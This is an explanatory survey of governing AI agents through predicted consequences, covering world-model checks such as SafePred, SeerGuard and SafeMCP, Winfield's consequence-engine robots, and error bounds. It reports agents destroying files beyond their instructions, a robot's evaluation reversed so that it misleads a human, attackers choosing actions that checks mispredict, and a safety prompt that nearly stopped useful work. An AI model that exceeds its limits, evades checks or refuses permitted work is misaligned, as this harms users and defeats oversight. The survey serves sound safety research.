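# Conditions for governing an AI agent by the predicted consequences of its actions

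## How an agent is governed by predicted consequences

An AI agent is a program that takes actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and spending money, usually with a large language model choosing the next step. One way to govern an agent is with a predictive check, which forecasts the outcome of each proposed action and then allows, revises or blocks the action depending on whether the forecast outcome is acceptable.

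Governing an agent by predicted consequences draws on moral philosophy, where consequentialist theories judge an action by its results, and on control engineering, where designers have long used internal models to predict how a machine will respond. Roboticists combined the two in small laboratory experiments in the 2010s. In 2026 several research groups built predictive checks for language-model agents.

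For example, an office agent might have access to a company's shared drive and email. A manager tells it the disk is nearly full and asks it to free some space. The agent can delete old log files, move large files to another drive, or email colleagues to ask them to clear out their folders. Any of these may free the space. But the logs may hold the only record of a break-in, a payroll program may look for the moved files at their old location, and nobody can take back an email once four hundred people have read it.

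*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing the files they could reach, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Among the reports of confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwriting and 39% deletion. Among the reports that showed whether the owner could recover the data, 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of it. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. We can't use public complaints to estimate how often agents misuse files per task, because nobody reports an uneventful run, but they give a fair idea of the kinds of damage that occur.

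### The loop, step by step

The state is the situation at a given moment. For the office agent, it consists of the files on the drive, the space left, the instruction and the steps taken so far. The policy turns a state into a proposed action. In current agents, it is a language model and its prompt. Engineers also use "policy" for a written rule such as "never delete financial records", but "safety rule" is a clearer name. The reward is a number for how well the task is going, which here could be the gigabytes freed.

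The loop starts when the policy proposes an action. A world model, which predicts what happens next given a situation and an action, forecasts the outcome. An evaluation scores that outcome. A decision rule then lets the action go ahead, sends it back for revision or blocks it. Once the agent has acted, the state changes and the loop begins again. The horizon is how many steps ahead the forecast reaches.

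In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe governance by predicted consequences using a world model and a gate. The world model W takes the current context x, a candidate action a, the safety constraints P and a horizon h, and returns a forecast r = W(x, a, P; h). The forecast contains a yes or no on whether the future state is risky, a list of the constraints it would violate, and a written rationale. The gate G maps the forecast to a decision, b = G(r), which either admits the action or returns it to the policy. They also describe a looser arrangement with no gate, in which the policy receives the forecast as extra information and may keep its action anyway. The difference is large for governance because an advisory forecast leaves control with the model whose action was in doubt.

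*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for computer-using agents, which operate a desktop or a browser. Its world model is a language model that writes two prose descriptions of what an action would lead to. One covers the immediate change on the screen, and the other covers whether, in the longer run, the action advances the task, creates an irreversible obstacle or drifts from the goal. The model then lists the safety rules that the outcome would break, and a fixed function turns the list into a risk number r(a). The action passes if r(a) is no greater than a threshold τ. If no action passes, the agent receives the forecast as guidance, rewrites its plan and proposes again, up to a maximum number of attempts. If the last attempt also fails, the published algorithm returns no action, so whoever deploys it has to decide whether the agent then stops or asks a person.

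In one pass through the loop, the office agent's policy might propose deleting every log older than a week. The world model forecasts that this would free 40 gigabytes but leave no audit trail for the past quarter. The evaluation finds that the deletion would breach the company's retention rule, and the risk number exceeds τ, so the policy proposes compressing the logs and copying them to an archive instead. Chen and colleagues use lost audit trails as their example of a harm that surfaces late.

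In both of these systems, a single model forecasts the outcome and judges whether it is risky. This is convenient, but it makes errors hard to trace. When the check passes a harmful deletion, the model may have failed to predict the loss, or it may have predicted it but not classed it as risky.

### Rules that forbid kinds of action

The main alternative is to forbid certain kinds of action whatever their outcome. Philosophers call such theories deontological. One might hold, for example, that lying is wrong even when it would do some good. The software equivalent is a filter that refuses any command containing "rm", the standard Unix instruction for deleting a file.

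Such rules need no forecast, and a person can read them in advance. But the name of an action is a poor guide to its effect. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot use "rm" can delete the same file with "unlink", an option in the "find" command or a line of Python, while a harmless-looking build command can run a hidden script that copies the user's passwords. Filters that checked the command but missed its effect contributed to 52 of the 290 reports. Rigid policies that were too loose for some tasks or too strict for others contributed to 130. In one case, a user switched off delete protection so an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

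Some checks do more than apply a fixed rule but stop short of forecasting consequences. They assess whether a proposed action looks dangerous now, given the current state. Chen and colleagues call these checks reactive. In their example, an agent upgrades the operating system's own copy of Python to get a project running. The upgrade looks like a repair at the time, but it later breaks system services that depended on the old version, and fixing them may require reinstalling the operating system.

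An agent can also be governed by the observed consequences of its actions instead of predicted ones. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds every change in a staging area, shows the agent what its command actually did, and lets the agent or user undo it. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the other changes stayed in staging for the user to reject. Where staging is possible, it works better than a forecast because the agent and user can see the actual effect. It cannot help once an effect has left the machine. It also cannot make an agent forget a password it has read, so for that case the designers use a simple rule about which files the agent may open. The office agent's deletions could go through staging, but its emails could only be held in an outbox, which would not show how colleagues would react to them.

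### Gips's four prerequisites

*Towards the Ethical Robot*, a 1991 workshop talk by Gips that became a book chapter in 1995, predates all of this software. It lists four things a machine needs to reason from consequences: a way to describe the situation in the world, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict the situation that would follow from each action, and a way to evaluate how good a situation is. The robot then takes the action that leads to the best situation.

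Gips thought prediction was extremely difficult, but he saw the ethical question as how to evaluate the predicted outcomes. He noted that most consequentialist evaluations have the form Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ measures how well things go for person i and wᵢ is the weight given to that person. An egoist sets his own weight at 1 and everyone else's at 0, an altruist does roughly the reverse, and a utilitarian weights everybody equally. The formula doesn't specify what p measures (pleasure, happiness, something else) or whom to include. It also requires measures of well-being that can be added across people, and Gips knew of no way to get them. He therefore thought rule-based theories offered more hope for machines, and he considered the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, which include "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promise". But rules can conflict, as when keeping a promise would cause someone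 pain, and deciding which rule should give way often requires predicting what would happen in either case.

The first prerequisite, having the relevant facts, is easy to overlook. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* points out that proposed systems for moral reasoning in robots assume these facts are already available, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. The office agent has the same difficulty, because it can't tell from a log file's name or size that an investigator will want the file next month.

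### Robots that simulate before they act

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, put all four prerequisites into a machine small enough to follow in full. Their robot, A, crosses an arena towards a goal. The arena contains a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square. A second robot, H, stands in for a human; it cannot sense the hole and may drive straight towards it. Robot A carries what the team calls a consequence engine, a simulator that plays out each action A could take next and reports what would happen to both robots. An evaluator then gives each outcome a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). The paper illustrates the scoring with four actions:

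| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to "human" | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, "human" falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Low-speed collision |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, "human" falls in |

The decision rule has two branches. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human. In the table the second branch applies, so the robot turns right and collides with the human, which it would normally avoid. A rule against bumping into people would have prohibited the only action that helps.

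The real robot had time to consider about 30 actions per round, each a move to a point on a grid around the hole and the goal. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time and the engine restarted every half second, so each round allowed about 300 seconds of simulated time, with 10 seconds for each action. An article by Winfield on Robohub, a robotics site, describes the engine as a governor that runs alongside the ordinary controller and inhibits actions that score badly. A bad score can mean that an action is unsafe, unethical or not allowed.

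A avoided the hole every time when it was alone in the arena. When H headed for the hole, A left its path and drove at H, triggering H's obstacle avoidance, which turned H away. This also worked in every run. The forecast was crude because it assumed that H would keep going in a straight line at its current speed, which real robots do not quite do. But the engine restarted the forecast twice a second from the robots' true positions, so the error shrank as A came closer.

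Then the team added a second endangered "human", at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that over 33 runs A saved one of the two in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14. A had time to save one, but in the failed runs it set off towards one robot, switched to the other when the scores shifted, and reached neither. Most of the successes resulted from noise, since small differences in starting position or timing led the engine to register danger to one robot first.

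In those 14 runs, the engine correctly detected that both robots were in danger. The decision rule failed because it had no way to break a tie and kept no record of the choice it had made half a second earlier. The constant restarting kept the forecasts accurate with one robot, but made the choice unstable with two. The team deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide whom a robot saves. That is a sound reason not to rank people, but a weaker reason to leave out a coin toss and a rule to stick with the result. Those would have ranked nobody and would probably have saved one robot in most of the runs.

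### Reversing the evaluation

A robot with the same design can also be made to do harm deliberately. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a guessing game with two buttons on the floor, one that brings a reward and one that brings a penalty. The assistant robot knows which is which, but the "human", again a robot, does not. About once a second the assistant considers five actions: do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. To forecast the outcome, it infers the human's target from her direction of travel, extends both robots' paths, and assumes that she will go wherever it points.

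The evaluation gives each player a value between 0 and 1 that rises with that player's final distance d, in metres, from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Standing on the wrong button is worth about 0.08, and standing a metre away from it is worth more than 0.99. The assistant takes the action with the highest total value, as long as the best and worst actions differ by more than 0.2. One line of code defines this total. If the total is the human's value, the assistant leaves her alone when she is right and points her to the correct button when she is wrong. If it is the assistant's own value, the assistant walks to the rewarded button and ignores her. If it is the negative of the human's value, the assistant waits until she is heading for the correct button and then points to the other one.

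The evidence is slight, with three repetitions of each case, and Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in the published version, call the result hardly surprising. They still conclude that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. They argue that explicit ethics concentrates a machine's conduct in a few rules, which makes an easy target for an attacker. The experiment can't support a conclusion that strong, because it shows how little someone with access to the code has to change, but not how hard that access is to get or how much harm a car without any such check would do. It does establish that a good forecast serves any evaluation equally well, since the helpful robot and the hostile one both rely on the prediction that the human follows advice.

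### What "reliable" means

No check will catch everything, so a claim that one is reliable has to state how much harm it lets through. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow their approach from aviation and nuclear engineering, where regulators set explicit limits; the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Their safety score for an agent is

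1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

with severity at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99. So does an agent that commits a grave one in 1% of tasks. Most offices would much prefer the first, which is why a bound on the product is too weak and the rate and the size of harm each need their own. Rabanser and colleagues have a related worry about averages, and keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere cannot hide a rare disaster.

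An agent can also meet a bound on harm by doing nothing. Chen and colleagues tested a generic safety prompt on desktop tasks with delayed risks. Compliance with the safety rules rose from 93.2% of tasks to 100%, but successful completion fell from 22.7% to 2.3%. Reliable governance means keeping both the rate and the size of harm below a stated bound while the agent still does useful work. For the office agent, the company might accept one misplaced but recoverable file per thousand clean-ups, set a far lower limit for permanent loss of records, and require the agent to free the space in nine cases out of ten.

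### The links that can fail

Between the proposal and the action there are five places where things can go wrong, and the office agent can illustrate each of them.

The forecast may be wrong. The world model has no record that the payroll program reads from the old folder, so it predicts that the move is harmless. A check's recall is the share of harmful actions that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed actions would do harm, and the check flags 15 of them and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Recall is 75% and the false alarm rate is 5%, but more than three quarters of the alarms are false. If the forecast includes a probability, calibration also matters. Forecasts are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten actions with a stated 10% risk turn out badly.

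An impact measure may compare an action's effects with the wrong baseline. The measure is a number for how much the action changes the world relative to that baseline, which is a course of events such as what would happen if the agent did nothing. If a nightly script would delete the same logs at midnight anyway, deleting them at noon changes little compared with doing nothing but a lot compared with the drive's current state.

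Value coverage is the extent to which the evaluation represents everything people care about in an outcome, and it may be incomplete. For example, when an agent clears space on an office drive, an evaluation that counts only gigabytes freed and files lost would omit a colleague's embarrassment if the agent mentioned their holiday videos in an email to the whole department. Gigabytes freed is a proxy, an incomplete or approximate objective that stands in for what people want, which here is a working drive and an office that runs as before.

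The judgement of which outcomes count may be unreliable, even when the evaluation can include all of them. The IT department regards old logs as clutter, the compliance officer regards them as evidence, and somebody's view has to go into the evaluation. Gips's question of who counts as a person involves the same kind of judgement, as does the single line of code in Vanderelst and Winfield's robot.

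Finally, the decision rule may handle a good forecast badly, as it did in the 14 runs in which Winfield's robot saved nobody. A common rule multiplies predicted impact by a conservatism parameter, λ, and subtracts the result from the task reward. The agent deletes the logs if λ is too low and leaves the disk full if λ is too high. In agents that run on language models, a forecast can also reach the policy and have no sensible effect on it. Zhao and colleagues therefore test separately whether a forecast is accurate and whether the agent uses it faithfully.

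How often each link fails depends on the action domain, a kind of action with its own effects and errors, such as editing files, sending messages, moving money or influencing people. For example, a world model that has learned from thousands of file deletions may predict the effects of another deletion very well but predict poorly how four hundred colleagues will react to an email.

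## Predicting what an action will do

A predictive check can only stop harm that it predicts. Winfield's robot made its forecasts with a hand-written simulator, which is feasible for wheeled robots on a flat floor because the rules of motion are few and known. Nobody can write such a simulator for an office network or the web. Checks for software agents therefore use a model trained on records of past actions, a general language model that describes what will happen, a model that assesses risk without describing what will happen, or a trial run on a copy of the system.

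### Ways to obtain a forecast

A learned transition model is a statistical model fitted to records of a state, an action and the state that followed. Given a new state and action, it returns the next state, or a probability for each possible next state. Feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point produces a forecast of several steps, called a rollout. Training the model requires many records from the kind of system the agent will work in, including records of things going wrong, which are scarce. In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) concluded that technical, ethical and legal obstacles ruled out collecting examples of risky mobile phone actions on a large scale, so they gathered a small set by hand and added invented examples written by a language model.

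A general language model already holds much of this knowledge because it was trained on manuals, error reports and forum posts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) attributes this ability to how the models are trained, since learning to predict the next word in text that records actions and their results includes learning to predict results from actions. An engineer can therefore describe the state and the action in a prompt and ask for the next state in words, with no further training. The method fails when the prediction depends on local facts that were not in the training text. For example, the model has learned what "rm" does, but not that a particular company's payroll program reads from a particular folder. Further training on records of interaction improves the predictions and makes the language model a learned transition model too.

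A model can also skip the description and state only whether the action will lead to harm. Zhao and colleagues call this direct prediction, and contrast it with iterative prediction, in which the model writes out each later step before judging the last one. Direct prediction takes little compute and has no intermediate steps to get wrong, but when the verdict is mistaken, nobody can see which consequence the model missed. There is also some evidence that writing the forecast down helps. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained a model to summarise what would probably happen next and then give its verdict. Agents did the harmful thing in 7.2% of test cases on average with the summary, and in 12.3% without it. A version trained from the start without forecasting did worse still, at 14.9%, which suggests that the first model's being used to a summary was not the only reason it did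 worse without one.

The most direct way to predict what an action will do is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where a program can run without affecting the original. For example, a check can copy an office drive, run the agent's command on the copy, compare the copy before and after, and delete it. The check doesn't have to work out in advance what a hidden build script does, because it runs the script and observes the changes. It can also try several alternatives and discard all the results, whereas the staging area that Zhong and colleagues built holds the changes from the agent's working session until somebody accepts them.

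A trial goes wrong where the copy differs from the original. If the payroll program isn't running in the copy, moving its files does no visible damage. An email has to go to a stand-in mail server, and somebody must decide what the stand-in replies, so the trial depends on a forecast again once an action affects anything outside the machine. In ToolEmu, a widely used set of tests for agents, a language model simulates all the tools. A trial that lasts seconds also can't show harm that takes months to surface, and the real system may change before the agent acts on it. Zhao and colleagues verified forecasts for single actions in a sandbox, but violations still occurred later in the run.

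### SafePred in detail

SafePred, the check by Chen and colleagues from February 2026, uses a prompted language model as its world model. The input has six parts:

x = (s, a, I, 𝒫, T, p)

Here s is the current screen, as the structured text that screen readers use; a is the candidate action; I is the user's instruction; 𝒫 is the set of written safety rules; T is the record of recent steps, at most seven in the experiments; and p is the agent's current plan. Before any task starts, a language model extracts the rules from the company's safety documents and merges duplicates. The designers add one general rule, that every action must serve the user's task, so the check can flag an action that drifts from the goal even if no specific prohibition covers it.

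The world model makes two forecasts. The short-term forecast lists what will appear on the screen, what will disappear and what text will change. The long-term forecast is a single judgement about the rest of the task, not a sequence of predicted screens.

The model generates an explanation for each rule violation it forecasts. Its prompt limits violations to the agent's own actions, so a malicious instruction on a web page is a violation only if the agent follows it.

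If the risk number exceeds the threshold τ, the agent uses the world model's guidance to revise its whole plan as well as the next step, so that the warning still applies ten steps later. In one case, an agent was about to run a script that needed an administrator's password. The world model predicted that the agent would write a placeholder password into the command, where logs or saved scripts could expose it. After receiving the guidance, the agent stopped at the password prompt and waited for a person.

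Chen and colleagues avoid rollouts for two reasons. World models are usually trained to predict only the next state, and their predictions become less accurate when chained. Also, a page can change or an attacker can plant an instruction at any point in a task, so a rollout of limited length can't cover every trigger. If the model predicts the long-term effect directly, it doesn't have to generate fifteen screens in detail. But this doesn't supply missing knowledge, so a model without information about which services depend on the old version of Python will miss the breakage with either method. Rollouts are also easier to check, because someone can compare each predicted step with what happens, while a prediction such as "this creates no lasting obstacle" is much harder to score.

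The experiments used 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm test set. They also used WASP, a test set in which an attacker has planted instructions in websites. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and a larger model, Qwen3-Max, made the forecasts. The table compares SafePred with HarmonyGuard, a reactive check that judges the current action against written rules, and with running the agent unchecked.

| | OS-Harm: complied with rules | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: complied with rules | WASP: completed task |
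|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These gains are large and, unusually, include task completion, but they are weak evidence of foresight over long periods. The WASP attacks are immediate risks, visible on the page when the agent acts. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involve delayed harm, and the 35.0% success rate printed for SafePred on those tasks repeats its rate for all 100. The paper's other figures imply that SafePred complied with the rules on all 44 and completed 11, compared with 41 and 10 with no check. Removing the long-term forecast brought the results back to about 41 and 10. A difference of three tasks in compliance and one in completion could easily be chance.

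When only labeling individual steps on WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. SafePred's advantage in full tasks may therefore come more from its guidance and replanning than from better detection.

The results depended considerably on the quality of the forecaster. Smaller models without extra training tended to treat reasonable exploration as dangerous, and compliance on OS-Harm fell to between 92% and 94%. A small model trained to imitate larger ones reached 94%, but its training examples also came from OS-Harm, so the result doesn't show how it would do on unfamiliar tasks. The full check nearly doubled the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and roughly tripled the running time.

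Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests mostly cover immediate violations and so can't show much about delayed or cumulative harm. They report that the main failures came from confusing hostile text with harmless warnings, and that vague safety rules make this confusion worse. They recommend using predictive and reactive checks together.

### Other designs

Three systems from June and July 2026 keep the forecast but change its content or what follows from it. The model that Xiong and colleagues trained forecasts the rest of the run in a short summary. Its training reward for a summary was

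(1 − w) · similarity + w · usefulness

where similarity measures agreement with what happened next in the recorded run, and usefulness measures how well the model judged safety when it relied on the summary. Rewarding similarity alone gave poor results. Agents did the harmful thing in 14.5% of cases and completed only 35% of harmless tasks. With equal weights, the figures were 7.2% and 68%. Most of what happens next in a run has no bearing on safety, so a summary can resemble the future closely and leave out the one event that matters.

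They also gave the check a summary of the true continuation, which no real check could have. The harmful share fell only from 7.2% to 5.2%, so in these tests, better forecasts of that kind could have removed less than a third of the remaining failures. The check was much weaker early in a run. When it could see only the first quarter, the harmful share was 28.0%, compared with about 43% for agents with no check. A language model simulated the tools in the training runs, so the check learned to predict a simulator, and real tools may be harder to predict.

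SeerGuard, the phone system by Yu and colleagues, predicts only one step ahead. It first checks whether the user's instruction is safe. Then, before each tap, it describes what the next screen will show and labels the tap safe or unsafe. It predicts in words because generating an image of the screen would be slow and most of the pixels are irrelevant to safety. If it labels a tap unsafe, it ends the task without replanning. Its model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people and about 50% for guessing.

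Another model, trained from the same base only to predict screens, also beat the base model on those questions, but it recognised 51.0% of unsafe runs, against the base model's 63.7%. Adding safety examples raised SeerGuard's recall to 79.4%. Its precision was 66.4% on equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Its designers list reducing both missed risks and false alarms as future work.

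Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, put the check on the server that supplies an agent's tools. The server forecasts the state after the current tool call and classifies it as safe, critical or unsafe. It blocks calls that lead directly to an unsafe state. In a critical state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but at least one available action could cause a catastrophe, so the server removes the dangerous tools from the list before the agent makes its next choice. For example, if an agent with administrator rights can no longer switch off the firewall, it may open only the port it needs.

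On ToolEmu, SafeMCP raised the safety rate of a GPT-4o agent from 42% to 99%, while the agent's usefulness score fell from 25% to 22%. The training data used tools from ToolEmu, so the test resembled the training. Wang and colleagues say that precision depends on how complex the environment is, and that transfer to new domains without extensive local data remains an unsolved problem.

### How error grows with the horizon

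SafePred's designers had good reason to distrust long rollouts, and a short calculation shows how large the problem is. Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy, and at every state the model's distribution over next states differs from the true one by at most ε in total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If ε = 0.01, the model's probability for any event one step ahead, such as a file surviving, is within one percentage point of the true probability.

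Now run the real system and the model side by side from the same state. The policy sees the same thing in both, so it proposes the same action. (If the policy is random, give it the same random numbers in both.) The two distributions over next states overlap in all but ε of their probability, so it is possible to draw the two next states together in such a way that they are identical with probability at least 1 − ε. If they are identical, the argument repeats from the new state. The runs therefore stay identical for H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. While they are identical, harm occurs in both or in neither. Writing p for the true probability of harm within H steps and q for the predicted one,

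|q − p| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε

With ε = 0.01, the middle term is about 0.10 for ten steps and 0.40 for fifty. The simpler bound Hε gives 0.50 for fifty steps. To keep the error below 0.05 over fifty steps, ε must be at most about 0.001.

The worst case described by the bound can occur. Suppose each step carries a 1% chance of destroying the records, but the model assigns this no probability. The model is off by only 0.01 at each step, yet over fifty steps it predicts no risk when the true risk is about 40%. Predictions of harm are usually more accurate than this, because many errors concern details that don't affect harm, and others cancel out.

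Rare harms are harder to rule out because the predictions must be more accurate. If a company wants to keep the chance of permanent loss below one in a thousand, an error of 0.01 in the predicted chance for a single step is already ten times that limit, so the company can't confirm that it has met the limit.

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a more general result in reinforcement learning, now known as the simulation lemma. If a model's transitions and rewards are close enough to the real ones, any given policy will earn nearly the same total reward in both. In a common modern form, with known rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the total is off by at most εH(H − 1)/2. The error can grow with the square of the horizon because one wrongly predicted transition may affect the reward at every later step. The harm bound grows only in proportion to H because it covers only whether harm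 occurs at all. The squared bound applies to a count of lost files, since each step can lose another one.

A check can avoid long chains of predictions by making a new one-step forecast from the real state each time, as Winfield's robot did twice a second. This works as long as the agent can still avoid catastrophe. Wang and colleagues therefore define the unsafe region to include every state from which all available actions lead to catastrophe, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Classifying a state as unsafe in this sense requires knowing what can happen after the next step.

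The bound no longer holds when the agent reaches states on which nobody has tested the model. Engineers estimate ε from recorded runs, usually as an average, so the estimate does not cover states that never occurred in those runs, where the error can be as high as 1. If δ is the probability that the agent leaves the tested region during the run, the bound becomes δ + 1 − (1 − ε)^H, and δ can easily be the larger part.

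A predictive check can raise δ, because when it blocks an agent's usual action, the agent will try a less usual one. An agent that searches many plans for one with a good forecast is also likely to find plans whose consequences the model predicts wrongly.

### How faithful language models are as world models

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models predict the next state in five text environments. It compared models given only three examples in the prompt with small models fine-tuned on recorded runs, tens of thousands for most environments. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the environment's real response exactly.

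The researchers also tested whole runs by having an agent carry out a task inside the world model, then replaying its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of those replayed actions divided by the agent's ordinary success rate. In the table, the fine-tuned model is Qwen2.5-7B and the ratio is an average over seven agents.

| Environment | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Consistency ratio |
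|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (simple science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (calls to software services) | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

The prompted models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help. The difference between environments is likely to last longer. In the household, science and adventure games, a few fixed rules determine outcomes, and accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 recorded runs. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, very small by current standards, learned most of the rules. Accuracy on WebShop kept improving up to about 70,000 runs, and accuracy on StableToolBench was still improving at 160,000 examples.

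Exact matching marks a prediction wrong even if it differs only in wording, as "the door is open" does from "you see an open door". This explains how TextWorld combines 70.6% accuracy with a ratio of 0.92. In WebShop the simulation did drift from the real environment, mostly because the model couldn't guess which products a search would return. When the researchers started the simulated run from real search results, the ratio for a GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. An office check could likewise start from real data by listing the folder's contents before predicting what a deletion would do.

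The world model scored highest in ALFWorld and SciWorld, where it received a full description of the initial state, including things hidden from the agent. A deployed check may not have that information. The world model received less information in the other environments, so its lower accuracy there may be partly due to missing information and not only to the environments' complexity.

The forecasts also depended on which agents' behaviour the training data covered. The main world models learned from runs by GPT-4o, and their forecasts were less reliable for weaker agents, which got into situations that GPT-4o seldom reached. In SciWorld, the researchers compared a model trained on 4,000 GPT-4o runs with one trained on 1,000 runs from each of four agents. For GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the four, the consistency ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81. The average for all agents outside the training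 set rose from 0.83 to 0.91. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was among the four, the ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.75, so broader coverage with the same amount of data did not help every agent. The result fits the δ term in the horizon bound, because a model can forecast well for the agent that produced its training data and poorly for another agent doing the same job.

Li and colleagues also tried a simple predictive check in WebShop, where checking out ends the task and can't be undone. The agent simulated the checkout first and went ahead only if the model predicted success. With at most two simulations allowed, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but with up to fifty it rose only to 25.6%. GPT-5 gained about two percentage points with two simulations and half a point with fifty. The researchers suggest that repeated checks change the agent's behaviour until it no longer resembles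 the runs on which the model trained.

All these tests measure whether the agent's task succeeds. A world model could have a ratio of 1 and still fail to predict every side effect that the task doesn't depend on, such as the broken payroll program. Most of the prediction errors that matter for governing an agent concern these side effects.

### Limits that better models don't remove

Some uncertainty would remain even if the model had learned the rules of the environment perfectly. Li and colleagues give the example of a closed drawer in ALFWorld. Its contents affect what will happen, but the text that the agent sees doesn't mention them. The best possible forecast then averages over the hidden possibilities:

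P(harm | o, a) = Σₛ P(s | o) · P(harm | s, a)

where o is what the check can observe and s runs over the full states compatible with it. If one in twenty folders that look like this one is in use by some hidden program, the correct forecast for moving it is a 5% chance of breakage. More training won't improve on 5%, but searching the configuration files for the folder's name might bring it close to 0 or 1. A check that can look before it forecasts is therefore better off than one that has to judge from the screen. It should also report a probability. SafePred and SeerGuard describe a single expected outcome, and a single outcome has no room for the one folder in twenty.

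Sensitivity to small changes limits the horizon in a different way. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small initial error d grows roughly like d·e^(gt), where g is the growth rate and t is time. The forecast stays within a tolerance D until about

t = ln(D/d) / g

Measuring the starting state more precisely extends a forecast only a little, because the forecast's range grows with the logarithm of the precision. If errors double at every step, a thousandfold gain in precision adds only about ten steps. Forecasts of probabilities can remain useful after exact forecasts fail, as climate forecasts do beyond the range of daily weather forecasts. Office software is mostly more predictable than the weather, but small differences can still change its results abruptly. For example, one wrong character in a path can cause a program to delete from the wrong folder, and when two programs save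 the same file a moment apart, the version that remains can depend on which finishes last.

People are also hard to predict because they react both to what the agent does and to what they expect it to do next. Suppose the office agent emails four hundred colleagues to say that it will clear old folders on Friday. Some will delete files, as the agent intended, but others will make a second copy of everything on the same drive. If the deadline slips a few times, people will stop reading the emails. A model fitted to people's responses to the first email will then be wrong about the tenth, even if it described the first perfectly. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in the 1970s that relationships observed under one policy may not hold once the policy changes. An attacker who knows how a check works can exploit the same weakness by choosing actions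 whose effects the check predicts badly.

An agent can sometimes predict correctly even when people react to its prediction. Suppose the agent announces that a share x of colleagues will clear their folders, and the announcement causes a share f(x) to do so. The announcement is accurate if f(x) = x. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani pointed out in 1954 that at least one such x exists when f is continuous and both shares lie between 0 and 1. But to find it, the agent has to know f, which describes how these particular people react to this particular message. The accuracy figures from Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues are for game worlds, shops and phone screens, so they don't give a value of ε for four hundred people reading an email.

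## How well forecasts work as a safety check

Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so a check can classify nearly every action correctly and still miss most of the harmful ones. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of which would do harm, and the check flags 40 of the harmful actions and 140 of the harmless ones. It classifies 9,800 actions correctly, so it is 98% accurate, but a check that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate. Its recall is 40%, so 60 harmful actions go ahead, and only 40 of its 180 flags (22%) are correct.

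### Why most warnings about rare harms are false

Statisticians call the share of warnings that are correct the precision. If π is the share of proposed actions that are harmful, R is the recall and F is the false alarm rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In the example, π is 1%, R is 40% and F is 140/9,900, or about 1.4%. If harm became a hundred times rarer and the check stayed the same, only about one warning in 350 would be correct. For half the warnings to be correct at that rate of harm, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 25,000.

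Doctors have the same difficulty with rare diseases. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test finds every case but also flags one in 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of positive results are correct. If it also misses a tenth of the real cases, that figure falls only slightly, to 4.5%. For rare harms, then, whether anyone can trust a warning depends largely on the false alarm rate, though recall still matters because it determines how much harm goes undetected.

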